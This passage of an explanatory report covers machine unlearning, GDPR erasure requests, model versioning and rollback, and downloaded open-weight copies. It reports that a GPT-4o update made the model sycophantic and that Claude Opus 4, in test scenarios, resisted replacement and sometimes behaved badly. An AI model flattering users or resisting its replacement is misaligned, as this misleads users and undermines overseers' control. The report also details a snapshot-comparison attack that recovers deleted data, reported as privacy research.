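Later work suggests that this clean separation is difficult to maintain in a modern assistant. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason. Keeping the shared weights fixed made performance much worse at those stages, so they let each expert's training change the shared weights too and averaged the results. The method works well for upgrades, because a developer can replace the coding expert without retraining the others. It is worse for erasure than keeping the shared weights fixed, because deleting the coding expert would leave some influence of its data in the shared weights.

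Many existing models are mixtures of experts, but their developers can't simply delete the expert that contains the unwanted data. *EMO* (2026) found that ordinary models of this type break down when run on only a subset of their experts, and that developers get better results by training for modularity from the start. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports some success at moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts after training, but in one setting the model still scored 63% on questions about that knowledge after removal, down from 82%.

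### How can anyone check?

Suppose a company tells the insurance claimant from CNIL's example that its model has unlearned the details of the settlement. The claimant can repeat the questions that used to reveal those details, but they would be missing from the answers whether the company had deleted them from the weights or only added a filter.

To test unlearning, researchers often use a membership inference attack, which tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data. If the attack does no better than chance after unlearning, they count the unlearning as a success. Shrishak considers this test unreliable. A well-built model may resist such attacks, and so pass the test, even before any data is removed. Inspecting the weights cannot show whether the data was removed either, because two models can have similar weights even if their training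 data did not overlap.

An auditor can verify exact unlearning by checking the procedure: which shard contained the item, which checkpoint the company went back to and what data it used from there. This requires good data lineage but no judgement about the model's behaviour. Auditors can't verify approximate unlearning this way, and Graßhoff and colleagues found no standard method for verifying it.

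The alternative is to attack the model to try to recover the data. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a framework for testing models that handle both images and text, compresses the model and also trains it further on material that is related to the forgotten data but excludes the test questions. It then checks whether a very simple program can read the forgotten answer from the model's internal activity, even when the model no longer gives that answer. These tests are better than asking a direct question, but they require access to the weights, so a complainant could not run them on a hosted model without the company's help. Passing them also shows only that the model resisted the attacks that were tried.

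### Old snapshots can reveal what the new one lost

Even exact unlearning can expose the data it removes if someone has access to the versions of the model from before and after the removal. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) developed an attack that compares the probabilities the two versions give to each possible next word.

Suppose an attacker enters the start of a patient's record into both the old model and a new one that the company retrained without the record. The old model gives "flu" a probability of 40% and "asthma" 30%, so its most likely continuation is "flu". The new model still gives "flu" 40% but gives "asthma" only 5%. This drop suggests that the deleted record contained the word "asthma".

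The attack scores each word as log p(new) + w × (log p(old) − log p(new)), where w sets the weight of the difference. With w set to 2, ranking words by this score is the same as ranking them by p(old)² / p(new). This ratio is 0.4 for "flu" and 1.8 for "asthma", so the attack picks "asthma". To avoid nonsense, it considers only words to which the old model gave a reasonably high probability.

Wu and colleagues tried this on news articles from MUSE with a small language model, Phi-1.5. They gave the attack the first half of each passage and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly. It did so for 10.1% of the passages using the old model alone and 22.4% using the old and new models together. With the larger Llama 2 7B, the rate rose from 38.4% to 43.8%. On simulated medical records, it rose from 14% to 21%. The new model alone reproduced almost none of the news passages and none of the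 medical records, so the unlearning had worked by the usual standard.

Possible defences worked poorly. Adding ten times as much unrelated data as was removed made the attack only slightly less successful. Adding random noise during training was more effective, but only at levels that ruined the model.

The attack has limits. The attacker needs the start of the text and the word probabilities, which an ordinary chat window does not display. Wu and colleagues removed data only from a final round of training on a small dataset. Successive commercial models differ in so many other ways that the traces of one person's record might be impossible to find. The danger is greatest when a company makes a new version to carry out deletion requests and changes little else, as a conscientious company would.

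An old snapshot therefore preserves the old data and can also help an attacker work out what the company removed. The company can reduce this danger by withdrawing the old snapshot as soon as the new one is ready, although someone may already have downloaded it or saved its probabilities. Keeping both available for a few months so that customers can choose when to switch gives an attacker everything needed to compare the two snapshots.

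## What do AI companies do when they receive an erasure or takedown demand?

AI companies generally leave a released model unchanged when they receive an erasure request. They delete the person's data from their own files, keep it out of future training and sometimes filter the model's output. When a dispute becomes public, they may also withdraw a product while leaving the model's weights in use elsewhere.

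### Delete the data and keep the model

Privacy teams usually respond to an erasure request by deleting the source data everywhere it is stored and excluding the person's data from future training runs, fine-tuning and feedback loops, according to Divija Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft. They do not retrain models that have already learned from the data, Kota writes in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, written in June 2026 for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

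Kota defends prospective exclusion as the most honest answer a company can give, because a company can guarantee and audit it today, whereas machine unlearning is not yet reliable or verifiable enough to be the basis for compliance. The tests of approximate unlearning on open-weight models support Kota's claim about unlearning.

Kota's position depends on three conditions: the training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and an evaluation has already shown that the model is not memorising or leaking data. If all three hold, retraining would do little for the person's privacy, because the influence of their data is spread across billions of parameters. If any fails, Kota writes, "a planned refresh is back on the table". A planned refresh means retraining on the company's schedule, so even someone whose data the model leaks could wait months.

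The company itself normally judges whether the conditions are met, and the third is difficult to check. A model can do well on a general memorisation test and still reveal one person's telephone number, because nobody tested for it. The second condition is also less clear than it looks, because a large developer receives many requests from individuals, and following CNIL's advice to collect them and retrain periodically would mean counting them together.

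Kota admits that no regulator has tested the position in enforcement, and so puts more weight on the internal arrangements around it than on the position itself. Kota says the position "falls apart the first time someone pushes" if the privacy, legal, engineering and product teams do not agree on it. This is one practitioner's account, but the public policies of five large developers are consistent with it.

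### What five developers promise

The table compares OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI. The main documents are OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Anthropic's policy for people who do not use its products, and Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025). Google's older working paper, *Generative AI and Privacy* (2024), gives the company's view of unlearning. For Meta, the best descriptions come from a regulator's guidance to users, HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), and a privacy software company's blog post, Saltman's *Stop Meta AI From Using Your Facebook Data*.

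| Company | Training data | Outputs | Weights of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accepts objections | Can keep a person's data out of ChatGPT's responses, case by case | Considers corrections in light of "the technical capabilities of our models" |
| Google | Accepts objections | Accepts requests to correct inaccurate responses | Called removing the influence of data an unsolved research problem in 2024 |
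| Meta | Leaves objectors' public posts out of future training | Accepts concerns about personal data in responses | An objection does not undo past training |
| Anthropic | Accepts objections and deletion requests, with limits | Makes a "reasonable effort" to correct false personal data | Warns that correction may not always be possible |
| Mistral AI | Lets users opt out of training on their chats | Offers a general right to correct personal data | Warns that rights over training have "technical limitations" |

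AI companies make their most concrete promises about outputs. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a request form titled "Remove my personal data from ChatGPT responses". The person submits links to the chats, reasons for the request and proof of identity. OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers, among other things, whether the person has a public role, how old and how sensitive the information is, and whether it concerns someone who was a child at the time.

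OpenAI does not mention changing the weights, or extending the removal to products other companies built on the same models, as CNIL expects.

The promises about training data are weaker than Kota's word "guaranteed" suggests. A company can reliably exclude data that belongs to an account. For example, Mistral AI's users can switch off training with a toggle, and its business plans have it off by default, according to the company's *Can I opt out of my input or output data being used*. Text from the web is not tied to an account in this way. Anthropic says it does not link personal data in its training material to specific individuals, which limits its ability to find one person's data on request. In a request form that Saltman quotes, Meta gives a similar reason for not letting people access, correct or delete information it obtained from third parties.

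Meta's objection form has the same limit. As the HmbBfDI explains, an objection covers only what people post on their own accounts. If a friend posts a public photo of them, Meta can still train on it unless the friend also objects or deletes it.

Even data from an account can become impossible to find. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already stripped them of identifying details and separated them from the account to improve its models. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes the originals. Separating chats from accounts protects users' privacy from reviewers, but the company can then no longer tell which chats belong to a user who wants them removed.

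Companies therefore try to remove personal data before training, without waiting for a request. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* describes a custom tool that detects and masks personal information in the training data. Such filters can also match data that isn't personal. Google found that one kind of identifier it considered filtering had the same format as the four coordinates of a two-dimensional box, so removing every match could have made the model worse at geometry.

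OpenAI's public explanation of its weights is harder to accept. OpenAI states in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that its models do not store or retain copies of their training data, but the Munich court found that two of them contained copies of song lyrics. OpenAI also writes there that it removes duplicates to reduce the risk of repeating training data, and that it trains its models to avoid responding to requests for private information about individuals. This training changes the weights, but it applies one general rule to everybody, so OpenAI does not need to repeat it for each erasure request.

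### What an Irish regulator obtained from Meta

Meta's objection form is one of the clearer cases of a company building something because a regulator intervened. Ireland's data protection authority, the DPC, supervises many of the largest technology companies on behalf of the EU (DPC, 2025). In March 2024, Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. The DPC raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. The DPC then asked the EDPB for its opinion on whether models contain personal data.

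Meta revised its plans and was due to start training on 27 May 2025. By then it had made the objection form easier to use, given users longer notice, and updated its filters for training data and outputs. The DPC also required a report on how well these measures worked. The DPC's list of improvements includes no way to remove a person's data from a model after training.

A user who objected on 26 May therefore kept their posts out of the training altogether, while one who objected a month later could affect only what Meta did from then on. The HmbBfDI told users that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models and that current technology cannot remove its influence. This claim is too absolute, since a developer can retrain a model without the data, but it fairly describes what Meta offered.

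### The Holmen complaint

ChatGPT produced a false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who is not a public figure and has never been accused of a crime. In the story, two sons aged seven and ten were murdered and their bodies were in a pond near the family home. According to noyb's complaint (2025), the age gap between the boys was close to the real one. Holmen contacted OpenAI, which sent him a template reply.

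Besides an order to fine-tune the model, noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order the deletion of the false output and to restrict the use of Holmen's data during the investigation. It also suggested a fine. Fine-tuning is a modest demand, given that noyb believes only retraining the entire model could make Holmen certain that the story is gone.

In April 2024, noyb brought an earlier case for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI refused to correct the date and said it could only block the data on certain prompts. Press reports often connect this position with the later case. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism* reports that blocking requests by name was possible but too cumbersome to be a long-term solution. OpenAI had recently added a form for removing personal information, perhaps in response to such complaints.

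noyb argues that blocking is not enough, because the GDPR applies to data that a company keeps internally as much as to data it shares. This argument is stronger for the date of birth than for the murders. A model may well have memorised a wrong date from a website, and a block would leave it in the weights. The story about Holmen may have existed only when ChatGPT generated it, in which case there is no stored statement for OpenAI to correct.

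ChatGPT stopped giving the false answer after OpenAI added web search. *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (Lomas, 2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that the complaint concerned a version that had "since been enhanced with online search capabilities". Search was the most effective remedy in the case, but OpenAI offered it to users generally, and nothing suggests that it did so because of Holmen.

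noyb had directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company and argued that its Dublin office had no substantial say over the model, so that the Norwegian authority could decide the case. The case moved to Ireland anyway. According to noyb's record of the case, the DPC was the lead authority by 30 June 2025, and the complaint was still pending about 20 months after noyb filed it. The DPC has therefore not yet decided whether OpenAI must change the model. It counted output filters among Meta's improvements, which suggests that it might accept one here, but Meta's case was about permission to train and did not involve a false accusation.

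Under OpenAI's current procedure, Holmen would have a strong request because he is a private individual, the information is false, and it concerns a serious crime and his children. He would still have to provide reliable evidence, since OpenAI says it cannot independently investigate disputed facts. He could probably use a criminal record certificate. If OpenAI agreed, it would keep the story out of ChatGPT's responses, which is less than noyb has asked for.

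### Blocked names and the withdrawal of Gemma

In late 2024, users discovered a much cruder filter, which ended a conversation when a blocked name such as Brian Hood's came up. Ars Technica's list of blocked names also included Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment.

Blocking a whole name stops true statements about a person as well as false ones. For Turley, it meant ChatGPT could not discuss his published work. OpenAI's current form asks for the incorrect details and the chats they appear in, so the company can at least try to suppress a single claim, though it does not explain how it does this.

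Google also left the model unchanged when it removed Gemma from AI Studio after Senator Marsha Blackburn's complaint. It said it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool for answering factual questions. Developers could still use the model through Google's API, and the weights remained available to download.

In both cases the company removed the form of access that ordinary users were most likely to use and kept developers' access open. This is a reasonable way to limit the audience for a false statement, but it doesn't affect the applications that developers build on the same weights, which was Blackburn's objection.

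### A dataset that changes when people opt out

In 2022, BigCode, an open research project led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, published its training data as The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed computer code. Programmers could check whether the collection included their code and ask BigCode to remove it.

BigCode carried out these requests by issuing new versions of its dataset, The Stack. Version 1.1 left out the code of people who had opted out by mid-November 2022, and version 1.2 also left out the code of those who had opted out by early February 2023. Anyone who downloaded The Stack had to agree to move to the most recent usable version. CNIL recommends a similar approach for models.

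The new versions did not change models that developers had already trained. BigCode trained a small model called SantaCoder on part of version 1.1 and a larger one, StarCoder, on version 1.2. If a programmer opted out in January 2023, StarCoder's training data left out the code covered by the request, but SantaCoder may have learned from it, and BigCode kept SantaCoder available for download. The terms required users to update their copies of the data but did not require anyone to retrain or withdraw a model.

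Programmers can still use the versions to check whether a model's training data reflects their requests. If a developer states that it used version 1.2, a programmer can compare that version's cut-off date with the date of their own request. Developers of leading chatbots rarely publish enough information for such a check. BigCode also had an easier task, because code on a hosting site is stored under its owner's account name. A newspaper article about Holmen would not be stored under Holmen's name, and other websites might have copied it.

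Mistral AI has part of what it would need to apply a similar rule to models, because it collects the usernames and email addresses of people who download its models from Hugging Face. It uses them to enforce its licence and announce new models. It could also use them to ask people to replace a model with one trained without certain data, though its privacy policy does not mention this use.

### What companies need in order to respond

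For these responses, companies need lists of exclusions, records of their data and filters much more than they need a way to alter weights.

An exclusion list has to contain enough information about a person for the company to recognise their data when it collects it again. Meta, for example, adds new data on a rolling basis, so it has to check for objectors each time. OpenAI keeps a record of each erasure request to verify that it has complied, and Mistral AI keeps data about privacy requests for six years. Neither company says that it uses these records to screen training data. A list of names alone would cause the same problem as the blocked names, because it would exclude data about everyone who shares a name with an objector.

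A company can use data lineage records to identify which models were trained on a person's data before that person objected. Anthropic decides how long to keep training data based partly on how long the models trained on it remain in service and how long it needs the data to investigate, reproduce or explain a model's behaviour. To apply these criteria, it presumably needs some record of which data went into which model. That record would also help with an erasure request, although the company would want to explain its models' behaviour even if it received no such requests.

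Filters require the most ongoing work. A company that replaces its model every few months has to retest each filter on the new weights, because a new model may phrase the same false claim differently. If the company rolls back to an earlier snapshot, it has to keep every filter added since that snapshot was current, or the blocked answers may return.

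## Why did AI companies build version control and rollback?

AI companies built version control and rollback mainly to keep customers' software working and to undo their own mistakes. They regularly label, replace, retire and roll back models, but they rarely alter a model's weights because of an erasure request. Legal demands have led to few visible changes in these systems. The clearest is a separate store of chat logs, which OpenAI created because a New York court ordered it to keep evidence.

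### How providers manage versions in 2026

A business that builds software on an AI model needs the model to behave next month as it does today. Anthropic therefore gives each model an ID that always refers to the same snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update the weights behind an existing ID and releases each new version under a new ID. Older IDs contain a date, as in "claude-haiku-4-5-20251001". Newer IDs, such as "claude-opus-5", contain no date but also refer to a fixed snapshot.

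Google lets developers choose between a specific version of a model and whichever version is newest. The name "gemini-3.5-flash" refers to a specific stable model, which Google says usually doesn't change. The name "gemini-flash-latest" refers to the newest release, and Google emails customers two weeks before changing which version that is. Google recommends the stable names for most finished products.

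A model's answers can change even if its weights stay the same. Anthropic warns that it can change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each word from the probabilities the model computes, without changing the model's ID. A regulator therefore cannot tell from the ID which safety classifiers were running on a given day.

Providers retire old models on schedules they publish in advance. The table compares the rules in OpenAI's retirement schedule, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google Cloud's *Model versions*.

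| Provider | Notice before retirement | What happens at retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews | The standard API stops accepting requests, though some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail, but Anthropic keeps the weights |
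| Google Cloud | Announces a date for a stable model once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access a month before that date | Requests typically return an error |

Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, two months after notifying developers and recommending Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a replacement. Anthropic does not redirect requests to another model, so software that still calls the old one gets an error. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Claude models on some of their platforms, so a model that Anthropic has retired may still be running there.

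Providers keep several versions available at once, so business customers can often roll back without the provider's help. In early December 2026, a customer who disliked Claude Opus 5.5 could return to Opus 5, 4.8, 4.7 or 4.6. Customers can also use the older models if a newer one becomes unavailable without notice, as Claude Fable 5 did for a time in June 2026.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

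People who use ChatGPT itself have less control, because OpenAI can move them all to a new version of a model under the same name. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the episode in unusual detail.

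The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, software scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

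The update lasted less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI started to release the update, and it finished on Friday.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly.
- **Monday 28 April:** It began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o.
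- **Tuesday 29 April:** Free users were back on the old version. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying users would follow later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

OpenAI still had the previous version of GPT‑4o, so it could roll back without retraining anything. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

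Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version while the others kept the old one. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial liked it. OpenAI had made the same mistake with the new reward signal during training, when it treated users' immediate approval as evidence that the answers were good for them.

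Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when its quantitative results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI had not announced the April update prominently because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it promised to explain future updates and their known limitations. None of these measures would help a person remove data from a model. OpenAI did not mention a legal demand as a reason for the rollback in either of its statements.

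### When finding the fault takes longer than reversing it

OpenAI knew which update to reverse, but Anthropic had a harder problem in August and September 2025. Users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, and three separate faults were responsible. All three were in the software and servers that run the models, not in the weights. The table combines dates from Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) and its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

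| Fault | Began | How Anthropic ended it |
|---|---|---|
| The router sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Corrected the router on 4 September and finished installing the fix everywhere by 18 September |
| A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers | 25 August | Rolled back the setting on 2 September |
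| New code for choosing words triggered a compiler fault, which could discard the most likely next word | 25 or 26 August | Rolled back the code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September |

Anthropic reversed the wrong TPU setting the day it found it, but by then the fault had been live for more than a week. The routing fault lasted a month. It affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much worse. At the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports.

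Several things slowed the search. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different kinds of chips, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's tests were not sensitive enough to detect the problem, and the company had no good way to match complaints with recent changes to its systems. Its privacy rules protect users by limiting which conversations engineers can read, but they also kept engineers from examining many of the failures they were trying to reproduce.

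The compiler fault had been present for months. Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, and its engineers removed the workaround the following August because they thought they had fixed the cause.

Anthropic also reversed the word-choosing code for Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the fault in that model. A company can therefore roll back before it understands a problem, if it has some idea which change to reverse. In August, Anthropic had too many candidate changes. It responded by designing more sensitive tests, running them continuously on the live service and building better tools for investigating complaints.

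A similar episode followed in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three product changes:

- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning, which it reversed on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude keep losing its earlier reasoning, and fixed it on 10 April.
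- On 16 April it told the model in the system prompt to be brief, which made its programming worse, and withdrew the instruction four days later.

The company took more than a week to find the cause of the lost reasoning, even though it had recorded every change. It promised to release risky changes gradually and to add soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before the company extends it.

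### Why companies keep old versions

These episodes explain why a provider keeps its last version ready to restore. It also keeps many versions running for a year or more because customers need stability. In an earlier version of its documentation, *All models*, Anthropic told developers that they could rely on dated snapshots for stable performance, and advised them to use specific versions in finished products.

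Running old models is expensive, though. Anthropic says that the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to their number, and that it retires models to free capacity for new ones. OpenAI told developers in an email, reposted on its forum as *Deprecation notice*, that it was retiring a group of older models to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model.

Keeping a retired model's weights in storage costs much less than running it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its released models and of all models in significant internal use from then on. Its reasons included that some users value a particular model and that researchers want to compare old models with new ones.

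Anthropic's other two reasons for preserving models are more unusual. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and sometimes behaved badly when it had no other way to prevent it. Anthropic hopes that preserving models will make retirement less threatening to them and so reduce this risk. It also thinks it possible, though speculative, that models have interests that matter morally. It interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences they express.

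Anthropic later went further for one model, Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot and, on request, to API customers, as *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains. It did not promise to do this for other models. Its general commitment to preserve weights was still in force in early December 2026. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called that commitment a step beyond anything seen at other AI labs. OpenAI must also be keeping the weights of some retired models, since it may offer customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

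Anthropic's commitment to keep its models does not mention the GDPR, copyright or any exception for erasure. Keeping every model can conflict with an erasure request, so the omission suggests that the company did not design its archive with legal demands in mind.

### Courts can require companies to keep data

Some legal duties prevent companies from erasing data. In American litigation, a company must preserve potentially relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. The New York Times and other news publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of what the chatbot had reproduced. OpenAI normally deleted some of these logs, such as those of chats that users had deleted.

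In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the publishers' request to make OpenAI preserve all its logs. She asked whether the company could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not say it would, and the publishers asked again. On 13 May, Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all output log data that it would otherwise delete from then on (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

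OpenAI asked the judge to reconsider, and Wang declined three days later. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein also left the order in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete their chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Password Protected's *New Frontiers in Spoliation* (2026), a legal commentary, describes the May order as one of the first to apply the duty to preserve evidence to AI output.

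The two sides later agreed to narrow the preservation order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), approved on 9 October, ended the general duty to save new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and to continue saving logs from accounts linked to website domains the publishers had identified. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs.

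All these orders concern records of conversations, and none requires OpenAI to keep a model's weights. No order to keep an old model appears to have become public in these cases. Two disputes in California came closer. In December 2024, OpenAI objected that a request from authors for all the models it used to train ChatGPT was too burdensome, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks to Limit 'Models' It Must Produce in Copyright Case* (2024). The following month, a judge there ordered OpenAI to give the other side's lawyers a complete dataset used to train GPT-4, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

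The general duty to preserve evidence may still cover weights. If a publisher claims that GPT-4 reproduced its articles, an expert may want to test the original GPT-4, and OpenAI would run a serious risk by deleting the only copy. The October agreement left in place the parties' duties under Rule 37(e), which lets federal courts sanction a party for losing electronic evidence it should have kept.

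The same snapshot could therefore be evidence in New York and the subject of an erasure request in Paris. The GDPR's exception for legal claims might let the company keep the weights, but the company would do best to store them apart from the systems that serve users. It could not then use that copy for rollback.

The New York case also shows that a legal order can lead a company to build something new. OpenAI created separate data tables for the preserved logs and had to be able to sort the logs by where each request came from. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan advise other companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product.

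### Did erasure and takedown law cause any of this?

If companies had built version control for their models because of erasure and takedown demands, it should look different from a system built for reliability and business reasons. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

| Feature | If erasure and takedown law were the cause | If reliability and business were | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
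| Timing of new versions | Retraining timed to legal deadlines or batches of requests | Releases when a better model is ready, rollbacks when one fails | No known retraining by a leading developer timed to an erasure deadline |
| Records | Lists of the requests that each version takes into account | Lists of versions, replacements and retirement dates | Companies publish the second kind for models, but not the first |
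| Old versions | Quick withdrawal, because they still contain the disputed data | Long overlap, so that customers can test the replacement | Two months' notice at Anthropic and usually six at OpenAI |
| Stored weights | Deletion after replacement | Preservation in case someone needs them | Anthropic promises to preserve them |
| Stated reasons | Privacy or copyright | Stability, faults, capacity and cost | Almost entirely the latter |

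The long overlap between versions is the best evidence, because it conflicts with what erasure requires. Suppose OpenAI removed someone's data by retraining a model and announced the old version's retirement on the same day. With six months' notice, the old weights would remain in use for three months after the last possible GDPR deadline. Anthropic's 60 days' notice would fit within an extended deadline but not the ordinary one-month limit. Pinned IDs also conflict with erasure, because the provider promises customers that it won't alter the weights they are using.

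The dates also support this, though less strongly. Anthropic announced the retirement of four numbered versions of Claude 1 in September 2024, with two months' notice and a process much like today's. This was before the European Data Protection Board stated that weights may contain personal data, and more than a year before the Munich court ruled on song lyrics, so neither can have caused the practice. The GDPR is older, so the dates do not rule it out as an influence.

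There is some evidence that legal duties also played a part. OpenAI allows itself to give shorter notice when "safety or compliance concerns" require it, so it has at least considered that a legal problem might force it to retire a model early. Regular releases also make it more useful to leave data out of future models, so a company that releases a model every few months for business reasons can carry out some legal requests in the next one. Outsiders can't tell from the releases whether those requests influenced the schedule.

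The evidence strongly suggests that AI companies introduced snapshots, retirement schedules and rollback for reliability and commercial reasons. Erasure and takedown law may have affected what companies put into new versions, but there is no good evidence that it led them to build the systems for replacing one version with another.

Company secrecy makes this conclusion less certain than the table suggests. AI companies do not publish the decisions behind retirement dates or say which erasure requests they took into account in a new training run. They also have good reason not to disclose legal motives. If a company admitted that it had withdrawn a model over copyright, the next claimant could use the admission in court, while promising stability attracts customers. The lack of stated legal reasons is therefore weaker evidence than the pinned weights and long notice periods, which customers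 can check.

OpenAI's schedule gives no reason for the short notice before two GPT-4o snapshots are removed from its API, so outsiders have to guess. On 14 October 2026, the company announced that it would remove them on 14 January 2027, which is half the minimum notice it promises for generally available models. A legal reason is conceivable, because GPT-4o is one of the two models mentioned in the Munich judgment. But OpenAI will remove GPT-4.1 and two smaller models, which the judgment does not mention, on the same day, and the judgment was already eleven months old when OpenAI made the announcement. GPT-4, the other model in the judgment, was removed from ChatGPT before the court ruled.

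## What happens to copies that others have downloaded?

A court or regulator can order the developer of an open-weight model to delete the files and stop sharing them, but the order does not change the copies others have already downloaded. Runway withdrew the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its original page in August 2024, and the developer of the Dutch language model GEITje withdrew it in January 2025. Copies of both models remained easy to find.

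### How one model becomes many

People commonly fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data, merge it with another model by blending the two sets of weights, or compress it so it runs on a cheaper computer.

Suppose one weight in the original model is 0.62. Fine-tuning might move it to 0.65. Merging the fine-tuned model with one where the same weight is 0.55 might then give 0.60, which compression might store as 0.6. If the original developer later retrains the model without a disputed text and this weight becomes 0.40, none of the other versions change, because each is a complete file with no live connection to the original.

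To correct the descendants, someone would have to repeat every step from the new weights, using the same fine-tuning data and merging recipe. This is easier if a descendant was made with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. A user could attach the add-on to the corrected model, though it might work less well because it was trained for the old one.

### GEITje and its descendants

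Edwin Rijgersberg, a machine learning engineer, built GEITje as a hobby. He further trained all the weights of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, on 10 billion tokens of Dutch text. Some of the text came from Gigacorpus, a large Dutch dataset.

BREIN, a Dutch foundation that enforces copyright, had the training dataset Gigacorpus taken offline in the summer of 2024. BREIN's director found it difficult to determine how far AI companies had already used the data, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch copyright group shuts down AI training dataset*. Rijgersberg had already trained GEITje on it, so removing the dataset had no effect on the model, and BREIN acted against the model as well.

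BREIN objected that GEITje was trained on tens of thousands of Dutch books from Library Genesis, an illegal online library, and on news articles copied without permission. Rijgersberg relied on the exception for scientific text and data mining. BREIN replied that anyone could download GEITje for commercial use, and that the exception requires lawful access to the works. BREIN attributes this requirement to the AI Act, but it comes from the EU's 2019 copyright directive. No court ruled on the dispute. TorrentFreak's *LLM Taken Down Following Legal Pressure from Anti-Piracy Group* (2025) reports that Rijgersberg gave in because he could not afford a long legal battle.

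Rijgersberg's notice on Hugging Face's *GEITje-7B-chat* page confirms that he acted at BREIN's "pressing request". Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models and datasets. He deleted all the weights there, including the checkpoints saved during training, but other people had already built on them:

- **Compressed copies.** The company TensorBlock converted GEITje's second chat version into 12 files of between 2.7 and 7.7 gigabytes, the smaller of which fit on an ordinary laptop. Hugging Face's *GEITje-7B-chat-v2-GGUF* page still offered them in 2026.
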